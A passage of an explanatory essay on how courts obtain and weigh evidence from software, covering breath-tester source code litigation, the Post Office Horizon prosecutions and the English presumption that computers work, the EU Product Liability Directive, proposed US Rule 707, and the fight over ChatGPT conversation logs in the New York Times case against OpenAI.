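The drivers' lawyers returned to court in 2013 to enforce the order, saying that the State had not revised the software or built the required database of results. The court upheld the test again and found that the database complied with the order, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). Bellovin and colleagues cite a 2019 New York Times report that the State had never updated the software in its machines. The State's purchase contract also limited its own ability to investigate by prohibiting "reverse engineering" tests, according to the Forensic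 Research Group's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, a 2010 report from Seton Hall University's law school.

### Minnesota's Intoxilyzer 5000EN

The Minnesota dispute began in 2006, when a driver asked for the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, an infrared breath tester made by the Kentucky company CMI. The first disagreement was over who controlled the code. Steven Bellovin's *More on Access to Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2009) notes that the State owned it and that the State's contract with CMI provided for access by defence lawyers. The State could have enforced that contract without having to balance a trade secret against a fair trial. Techdirt's *Despite MN Supreme Court Ruling, Breathalyzer Manufacturer Refuses to Turn Over Source* reported that CMI still refused to hand over the code after the state's Supreme Court had ruled for the defence.

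Once the drivers' experts had the code, one judge, Abrams, heard the technical evidence for the whole state. According to Lori Swanson's *Intoxilyzers*, an account by a former state attorney general, the drivers questioned whether mobile phones interfered with the machine, whether its self-tests were accurate, whether it measured air volume reliably and whether its margin of error was too wide. Abrams found that the alleged errors did not affect tests that gave a numerical reading.

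Abrams did find fault with the "deficient sample" message, which the machine reports when a driver blows too little air. The message can make the driver look uncooperative, but under one version of the software it was unreliable unless other evidence supported it. A test that only compared the machine's numbers with known alcohol levels would not have checked this message.

In June 2012, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld these findings in *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings in Implied Consent Matters*. In *Breath Tests*, a commentary on the case, Denning (2013) concludes that the State "mostly won". The decision also prevented drivers from raising the alleged code errors at their own trials if the machine had given a numerical result. Justice Page dissented. Barring these challenges avoids repeating a long technical hearing for every driver, but it also means that jurors never hear evidence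 that the judge found unconvincing, which makes the quality of the one shared review very important.

### Withheld records in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, hundreds of drivers challenged a newer Draeger machine, the Alcotest 9510, in *Commonwealth v. Ananias*. A defence lawyer and a computer forensics expert analysed its code and reported that even a properly calibrated machine could give inflated results, and that the code did not correct for an ageing fuel cell. A court rejected their findings and held that the machines were reliable if properly calibrated, according to the law firm Dolan Zimmerman (2018). The complaint about ageing is puzzling because the evidence in *Chun* was that ageing lowers a fuel-cell reading, although the newer machine may behave differently.

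In a preliminary report, two software engineers who reviewed the 9510's code for a defendant in Washington State also said its readings might be inflated. They said the machine could record a result when it was too warm, with no warning on the printout, according to Criminal Legal News' *Clash Between Closed Source Forensic Tools and Confrontation Clause*.

The Massachusetts ruling depended on proper calibration, which was the job of the state police's Office of Alcohol Testing. In August 2017 Thomas Workman, a defence attorney, discovered that the office had withheld about 432 calibration worksheets. Prosecutors had not known about them either. Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts High Court to Weigh Fate of 27,000 Drunk Driving Cases* (2022) reports that the office had failed for years to maintain the machines in a scientifically reliable way and had routinely withheld evidence that could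 help defendants. Judge Robert Brennan barred the use of the office's breath tests taken from June 2011 onwards, a period that eventually ran to April 2019.

In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court extended the consequences to people who had not joined the challenge. Lindsay Hallinan had admitted in 2013 to facts sufficient for a guilty finding, after a breath reading of 0.23. The court held that the office's misconduct had made a fair hearing on the machine impossible in *Ananias* and had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants.

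These defendants no longer have to prove serious government misconduct. Those who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known about the misconduct, as the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update* explains. Some fail to show this. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth vs. D.H* (2025), a driver who had pleaded guilty in 2017 relied on *Hallinan* and lost.

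### Code, test runs and maintenance records

New Jersey also had problems with calibration. Technicians calibrate the Alcotest with vapour from heated solutions of known strength, and the vapour has the right alcohol concentration only if the solution is at the right temperature. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a thermometer traceable to national standards was "essential" to confidence in the results and that Draeger's own probes could not replace it. Even a machine with perfect code can give wrong results if technicians calibrated it at the wrong temperature. In *State v. Zingis* (2024), the parties argued before the same court over the availability of a 180-page spreadsheet of calibrations and solution changes across the state from 2008 to 2016. A challenger with such a list can look for patterns that one driver's paperwork would not reveal.

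Code review is still useful for deciding what to test. Bellovin imagines a breath tester that is sensitive to light. Officials might certify it by day while police mostly used it at night, and a defendant would have no reason to suspect a problem without seeing the code. The overflow in *Chun* was a real example, since it occurred only under conditions that ordinary tests did not create. But the compensation routine became known only when the programmer testified, so a challenger may also need to question the people who wrote the code.

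These cases do not show that maintenance records always matter more than code, since black-box tests can rule out more errors in a breath tester than in DNA-matching software. Approval of one machine is little evidence that its successor is reliable. New Jersey ordered a separate reliability hearing for the Alcotest 9510 in May 2023 and paused some prosecutions that relied on it. The pause lasted until December 2025, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Notice and Order Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025).

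## Legal presumptions about whether a computer system worked

In the breath-test cases, American judges heard evidence on whether the machines were reliable before deciding how courts could use the results. Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. They did so throughout the years when the Post Office was prosecuting its branch managers over shortfalls shown by a faulty accounting system. A new European Union directive reverses this presumption for some people injured by defective products. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court requires, the court must presume that the product was defective.

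### How the English presumption arose

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly and that any faults had not affected its output, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The test was not very demanding in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could testify that they worked.

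In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section "serves no useful purpose", the Law Gazette reported. The Commission believed most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by mistakes in data entry, which section 69 did not address. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000.

Parliament did not enact a presumption in its place. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, explains that courts returned to an older common-law rule that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", which the Law Commission expected to cover computers. Such a presumption saves "the time and expense of proving the obvious". Without one, a shop might have to call an engineer to testify whenever it used a till receipt as evidence.

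In principle, the presumption is easy to displace. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the burden moves to the party relying on the evidence, according to *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a notice from EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses.

A computer system can be right almost all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 balances. It is right 99.95% of the time, but it produces 60 false shortfalls in a year's 120,000 balances. If theft causes another 60, half of the shortfalls that investigators see are false. Prosecutors choose their cases from those 120 shortfalls, so the system's overall reliability is poor evidence about any one of them.

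### The Horizon prosecutions

Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run branches for the Post Office, a state-owned company. From 1999 the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system supplied and run by Fujitsu. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the shortfall. It could also investigate and privately prosecute the sub-postmaster, which made it the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor in the same case.

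Elkington's *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* reports that courts convicted over 900 people of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions.

The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for about £26,000, and he defended himself without a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court held that the burden was on him to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs.

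Seema Misra had lawyers and an expert witness at her 2010 criminal trial over a shortfall of about £74,000 at her branch in West Byfleet. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways Horizon might have failed, but he had only part of the records. Judges turned down repeated defence applications over missing disclosure. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

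Sub-postmasters could see a shortfall on their own screens, but not what had happened to the data inside Horizon or whether other branches had the same problem. Those who were prosecuted needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held it. According to Computer Weekly, BCS, the professional body for computing in the UK, told the government that defendants had struggled to get system logs, error reports and documentation, and that some lower courts lack the technical expertise to examine complex software.

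### What the hidden records showed

A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, eventually obtained many of the records by suing the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the technical questions in *Bates v Post Office (Horizon Issues)*.

Fujitsu's support staff kept a known-error log, which described faults and how to deal with them, and separate records of individual incidents. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log. When experts for the two sides could finally study these records, they drew up a table of 29 alleged bugs, and Fraser accepted most of them.

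One Horizon bug came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, where a worker recording the delivery of £8,000 in cash pressed Enter several times because the screen did not respond. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 similar events at 88 branches over five years.

The second important discovery was that people outside a branch could alter its accounts, which the Post Office had long denied. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that his team had done so. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that some of their insertions would look like the branch's own entries.

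The log showed that Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu knew about some of the causes. Remote access undermined the inference that somebody in the branch must have made a disputed entry. This evidence did not show what had caused each claimant's shortfall, but the claimants did not need to prove that to defeat the argument that Horizon was too reliable to be at fault. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, had calculated from average figures that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected this analysis. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat, and found that the version of Horizon in use until about 2010 was "not remotely robust".

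Few sub-postmasters could have paid for a case like this. Their claim was funded by Therium, a company that finances lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million shortly before the judgment came out, but about £46 million of this went on legal costs and Therium's return. The remaining £12 million or so left little more than £20,000 for each claimant, and the government later set up a separate scheme to compensate them. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said in a March 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its side of the case.

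In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because of failures in investigation and disclosure. Parliament overturned most of the others in 2024.

It is hard to say how many of these convictions the presumption caused. The journalist and lawyer David Allen Green suggests in *Computer says guilty* (2023) that the prosecutions might have gone differently under section 69, because the prosecution would have had to show that Horizon worked. After *Shephard*, however, a statement from a Fujitsu employee would often have been enough, and the Post Office did call Fujitsu employees as witnesses. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the crowdfunded blog Post Office Scandal, says its writer knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It probably did more harm as a background assumption,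 by making requests for error logs look speculative. Prosecutors who have to prove that a system worked may still win if they can keep its error logs secret.

### Reform in England and Wales

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* to ask for views on changing the rule. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Officials would have to decide where that line falls for evidence such as a phone photograph, which is a recording that software has heavily processed.

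The call for evidence closed in April 2025. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposed three levels of scrutiny, with the burden on the prosecution. Using different levels would avoid the practical objection to section 69, that it meant a full technical inquiry into every till receipt.

Reform has since moved slowly. In February 2026, peers debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) as a safeguard against another Horizon. When peers returned to it in March, Beamish said the consultation had ended up in the "too hard to deal with" category. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who also campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had the impression from a meeting with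 the minister that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules.

Procedural rules can require earlier notice or fuller expert reports. However, the committee that writes them agreed in June 2026 that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which remains a matter for the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026)). The rules may be equally unable to change a presumption created by the common law. As of December 2026, the presumption appears to be still in place. The Victims and Courts Act became law in May, with no sign that it restored section 69.

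Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in the March debate how someone accused because of a software glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system". Changing the burden of proof would not solve this problem without a duty to hand over the records.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) links the burden of proof to disclosure. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

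Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 9 gives claimants a way to get evidence:

- A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.
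- Disclosure extends only to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can take measures to keep them confidential, much as American judges do with protective orders for source code.
- The court can order a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate.
- Defendants can also obtain evidence from claimants if they show that they need it to answer the claim.

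Article 10 requires the court to presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required under Article 9, if the product fails to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

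A further presumption applies in technically complex cases when a claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

The directive would not have helped the sub-postmasters much. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the claimant did not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a false debt, and it does not apply to criminal trials.

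### One claim under both rules

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app whose AI model recommends insulin doses. One evening she injects 14 units, her blood sugar drops sharply, and she collapses and breaks her wrist. She says the app recommended 14 units, but the company's log shows a recommendation of 4.

In an English court, the company could rely on the log without first proving that the app and the logging system worked. The woman would need some evidence that one of them may have failed. A screenshot would probably be enough, but if she has only her memory, she is in much the same position as a sub-postmaster who insists that the cash was never missing. She could ask the court to order disclosure, and the court could draw conclusions if the company refused. But the court would not have to presume a defect, and under UK product liability law she must prove one.

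Under the directive, the claim might go as follows:

1. She shows that her insulin pen recorded a dose of 14 units and that other users have complained about excessive recommendations. The court finds the claim plausible.
2. She asks for the records of her session, the history of software updates, the results of safety tests and reports of similar errors. The court orders disclosure of the relevant parts and keeps them confidential.
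3. If the company fails to hand them over, the court presumes that the app was defective. A collapse from low blood sugar is typical of a defect that produces excessive doses, so the court also presumes causation.
4. The company can still win if it proves, for instance, that she misread the screen.

If the company discloses everything and nobody can explain what the model did, she would have to show that a defect was likely. The complaints from other users would then matter much more, and an expert might need to run the same version of the model to see how often it recommends excessive doses.

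The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has. A company that never logged its recommendations would have no log to withhold, so the claimant might have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

### Industry's objections

DigitalEurope, MedTech Europe and other trade associations objected to these provisions while the EU was negotiating them. They argued that the presumptions would in effect reverse the burden of proof. Since almost any AI product is technically complex, they feared that claimants would routinely qualify for the easier standard. They also warned that a low threshold for disclosure would encourage speculative lawsuits and put trade secrets at risk.

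The directive addresses some of the companies' concerns. Complexity alone does not trigger a presumption, because the claimant must also show that a defect or causal link is likely. Consumer groups wanted the burden of proof fully reversed, but EU lawmakers did not go that far. Companies cannot automatically refuse to disclose trade secrets, but the court can restrict who sees them. The companies' concern about the threshold for disclosure is harder to dismiss, because the directive doesn't define "plausible" and courts in 27 countries will have to interpret it. If courts read it strictly, claimants would need inside evidence to qualify for disclosure, which is the problem the sub-postmasters had.

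The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on showing fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It could have helped people who suffered unlawful discrimination by an AI system, for example when applying for a job. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claimants must therefore rely on national law and other EU rules, such as the right to an explanation that the Court of Justice upheld in the Austrian credit-scoring case.

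### Proposed US Rule 707

American federal courts require expert testimony to meet the reliability standards in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party may be able to avoid these standards by presenting a computer's conclusion without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts these rules, gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

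Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that was offered without an expert and that Rule 702 would have governed if it had come from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the Rule 702 standards. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

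Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was necessary. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Thomas Allman testified that he had found no case in which anyone tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026)). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Their concern was broader than Allman's search because it included facial recognition and DNA-matching software, which are not generative AI.

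The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence by letting parties present it without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule, reasoning that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

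The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new text covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. The party offering the evidence must show that the evidence will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party must normally provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, although a court may accept other proof in exceptional cases. It must also give the other side reasonable notice.

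The accompanying note would help challengers more than the rule's text would. Under it, judges should consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through research licences, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how it works. They should also ask what records the system keeps or deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not proved the method reliable, but validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome this. Unlike Article 9 of the EU directive, the draft does not itself order disclosure. A party that kept its records secret would risk having its evidence excluded. That would be a serious penalty for a prosecutor, but it would not help a claimant who needed those records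 to prove a defect.

Horizon would probably fall outside the revised rule, because it kept accounts and did not make the predictions, recommendations or decisions that define AI in the draft. Under the same committee's working draft on deepfakes, the challenger must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that AI fabricated the item. If the challenger does so, the other side must prove that the item is more likely than not authentic.

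The committee decided not to publish the revised Rule 707 for comment and planned to consult technology experts at a symposium in the autumn. Before the symposium, LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked whether parties can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

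## The New York Times and OpenAI: fighting over the records of what a model said

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft for copying millions of articles to build their AI products. The newspaper also says that ChatGPT's answers reproduce its articles word for word, which both sides call regurgitation. OpenAI says this hardly ever happens. The best evidence of how often it happens is OpenAI's own logs of users' conversations. Other publishers also sued, including the New York Daily News, Ziff Davis, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting. Judge Sidney Stein has heard the cases together in Manhattan since April 2025.

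### The newspaper's examples

The Times attached 100 examples to its complaint in which it had given GPT-4 a passage from an article and the model had continued with long stretches of the original text. OpenAI answered in a blog post in January 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug". The next month it asked the court to dismiss several of the claims. The Verge reported OpenAI's argument that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" and fed its own articles to the chatbot, and that "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products this way". OpenAI also said that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples.

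The examples could not show whether the problem was "a rare bug," as OpenAI claimed, because they did not show how often it occurred. To answer OpenAI, the Times needed to know what ordinary users had typed and what they had received.

### Inspecting the training data

The fight over evidence began with the data OpenAI had used to train its models. The fullest account is a motion that the publishers, filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), made in July 2026 asking the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct. The motion is partisan and heavily redacted, but it quotes many of the hearings and orders.

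At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. The court therefore approved a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches that were still running. In November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. The publishers said at the time that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, but they argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data. They spent another three months negotiating searches for the company to run.

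The News Plaintiffs said OpenAI had already done much of this work. An internal programme called Project Giraffe, which began in 2022, had produced tools for finding Times articles in the training data. OpenAI told the court that Giraffe addressed a question that was closely related to the publishers' but different.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

ChatGPT's users hold hundreds of millions of conversations a month. OpenAI keeps them in searchable form for about 30 days, then deletes some and compresses the rest for long-term storage, where only a few details such as the date remain visible. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every stored one that mentions the New York Times.

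In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting logs. On 13 May, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete (Wang, *Order*, 2025). The order covered chats that users wanted to erase, and OpenAI called it an "unprecedented" violation of privacy (Law360, *OpenAI*, 2025). The publishers say the deletions continued. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said OpenAI's compliance was still an open issue.

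A week after the May order, the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI objected that its costs would rise with every record it retrieved and processed. The two sides agreed on 20 million, which the publishers regarded as a first step. In August the publishers picked the conversations from a list of metadata, without seeing their contents.

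The two sides then disagreed about what they had agreed to. OpenAI said it would search the sample and hand over the conversations that concerned the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted all of it. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, whether or not it had agreed to. In her *Order*, she faulted the company for not explaining why the existing protective order and its own "exhaustive de-identification" failed to protect users. In December she refused to reconsider. She found that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence.

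OpenAI appealed to Stein, who could overturn the orders only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law. On 5 January 2026 he upheld them, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had relied on an earlier decision about wiretaps, but Stein thought ChatGPT's users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had recorded, because the users had voluntarily given their words to a company that kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

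### What 20 million conversations can show

By the 3/p rule, a sample of 20 million conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one copied article if the true rate is 1 in 6.7 million or higher. OpenAI's expert later found 24 verbatim copies in the sample, or about 1 in 830,000. The table compares the three sample sizes the parties proposed, using the same tests as the earlier table of trials. It assumes a random sample and a search that finds every copy.

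| Sample | Proposed by | Rarest rate likely to produce one copy | Lowest claimed rate distinguishable from its double | Copies expected at OpenAI's reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | OpenAI | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 24 |
| 120 million | Publishers | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 15 million | 144 |
| 1.4 billion | Publishers | 1 in 467 million | 1 in 174 million | 1,680 |

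The sample was therefore large enough to test an overall rate of about one in a million. A count of 24 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 36, which puts the rate between 1 in 1.3 million and 1 in 560,000. The sample was too small for finer questions, such as whether copying fell after OpenAI changed a model or added a filter, because 24 copies over two years average only one a month.

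### Why the publishers wanted the whole sample

OpenAI's proposal was fairer than the publishers made it sound, because it would have searched the same 20 million conversations, and dividing the number of matches by 20 million would still have given a rate. But the publishers couldn't have told from the matches how many copies the search had missed. A search for "New York Times" misses an answer that reproduces an article without naming the newspaper, and a search for 16 identical words in a row misses a copy in which every tenth word is different. If a search finds only half of the copies, the true rate is twice the reported one. With the whole sample, the publishers could broaden the search and sort the extra results by hand.

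The other conversations are also needed to calculate how often the model copies. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, which is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI argued that it should not have to hand over the rest. But most people who use ChatGPT to write code or plan a holiday have no reason to receive a Times article, so counting all their conversations makes the copying rate look very low. Suppose that users ask about a particular news story in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The sample would contain 2,000 of these, and 24 copies among them would be a rate of 1.2%. A challenger can calculate such a rate only by examining conversations in which no copying took place.

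### Privacy and de-identification

OpenAI called the order one of the largest transfers of private information that a federal district court had ever required. People discuss their finances, immigration status and relationships with ChatGPT, and those in the sample had no chance to object. The company's de-identification process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone. A detailed account of someone's divorce is still private without the names, and a reader who knew the couple might still recognise them.

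OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' chats with an internal tool built on OpenAI's models. The comparison has some merit, but the Times had claimed journalists' privilege for those chats, and removing names would not have hidden whose they were.

In a November 2025 letter, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. A later disclosure weakened OpenAI's position by showing that it had assembled and de-identified a separate set of 78 million conversations by June 2023. OpenAI resisted producing them, partly on privacy grounds. In May 2026 it said they had been available to the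 publishers on an inspection machine for over a year.

Wang relied on both de-identification and the protective order to answer the privacy objection. The order works only if every lawyer and expert obeys it, and it doesn't make the contents of the logs any less private.

De-identification can also damage the evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample after an AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at more than a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web domains. News articles contain many names, and redacting one in the middle of a copied 20-word sentence leaves two runs of about ten words, which a search for 16 consecutive matching words would miss.

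### The sampling dispute in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Wang relied partly on a California case in which music publishers accuse Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of copying song lyrics. The parties in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* also needed a sample of what the model had written. Judge van Keulen used Cochran's formula, a standard rule for sample sizes, in May 2025, and in August she ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. The formula is

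n = z² p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the expected rate, e is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The parties can reach very different answers with it, depending on what they choose for p and e. An opinion pollster who assumes p is 50% and accepts a margin of one percentage point needs about 9,600 people. A sample of 9,600 ChatGPT conversations would almost certainly contain no copied articles at all. To estimate a rate of 1 in a million to within half of its value, the formula requires about 15 million. A sample of 5 million gives a 95% chance of finding at least one copy only if the rate is 1 in 1.7 million or higher.

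OpenAI had cited *Concord* in favour of Cochran's formula, so Wang asked why the later order to produce the whole sample should not apply too. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered to hand over its sample and that van Keulen had decided only how it should do so. *OpenAI slams court order* reports that OpenAI also said the Anthropic records were single prompts with single answers, whereas ChatGPT's logs were complete conversations. Complete conversations reveal more about the user. They also give the model several chances to copy something, so a rate of copying per conversation is not comparable with a rate per answer.

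### What the two sides have argued from the logs

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asked Stein to decide the news cases without a trial. It compared the expert's 24 copies (0.00012%) with figures from the publishers' own experts, which ranged from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The lowest figure can't come from the 20 million conversations alone, because it would amount to less than half a conversation, but it would fit two copies in 108 million.

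The larger number includes 88 million older logs, which Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026. They date from before the company introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the experts identified 68 alleged copies in the 108 million logs in their opening reports, or 1 in 1.6 million. If the filter had made much difference, the older logs should have contained more copying, yet this combined rate is lower than the one OpenAI found in the 20 million. The comparison is rough, because different experts counted the copies and the older conversations include no answers based on live web searches.

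These figures are good evidence that verbatim copying was rare in the conversations OpenAI kept, but many copies could still have reached users. At a rate of 1 in 830,000, a service with 500 million conversations a month (an illustrative number) would produce about 600 copies a month.

Both sides also ran experiments with prompts of their own. OpenAI's expert tested 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in over 68,000 outputs. By the same 3/p reasoning, though, this result is compatible with up to 0.4% of the collection's 10.8 million articles being recoverable by such prompts, which would be more than 40,000 articles. In a second study, he used adversarial prompts on 19 articles and extracted an average of 2.3% of their text.

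The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that OpenAI has not released to the public. The experts got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each. OpenAI contrasts these results with the 16% that experts extracted in an earlier case about Google Books, which Google won. The Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, so even 1% would be 60,000 articles. At the illustrative 2 cents per trial used earlier, 250 million prompts would cost $5 million.

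Microsoft produced 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot, chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites. The publishers' expert found that 59,545 of them, or 1 in 138, shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had drawn on, according to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Microsoft calls this low for a sample so likely to contain copying. Because of how the conversations were chosen, nobody can convert the figure into a rate for ordinary use without knowing what share of all Copilot conversations mention these websites. The figure is also not directly comparable with the ChatGPT rate, because the products and the definitions of a copy differ.

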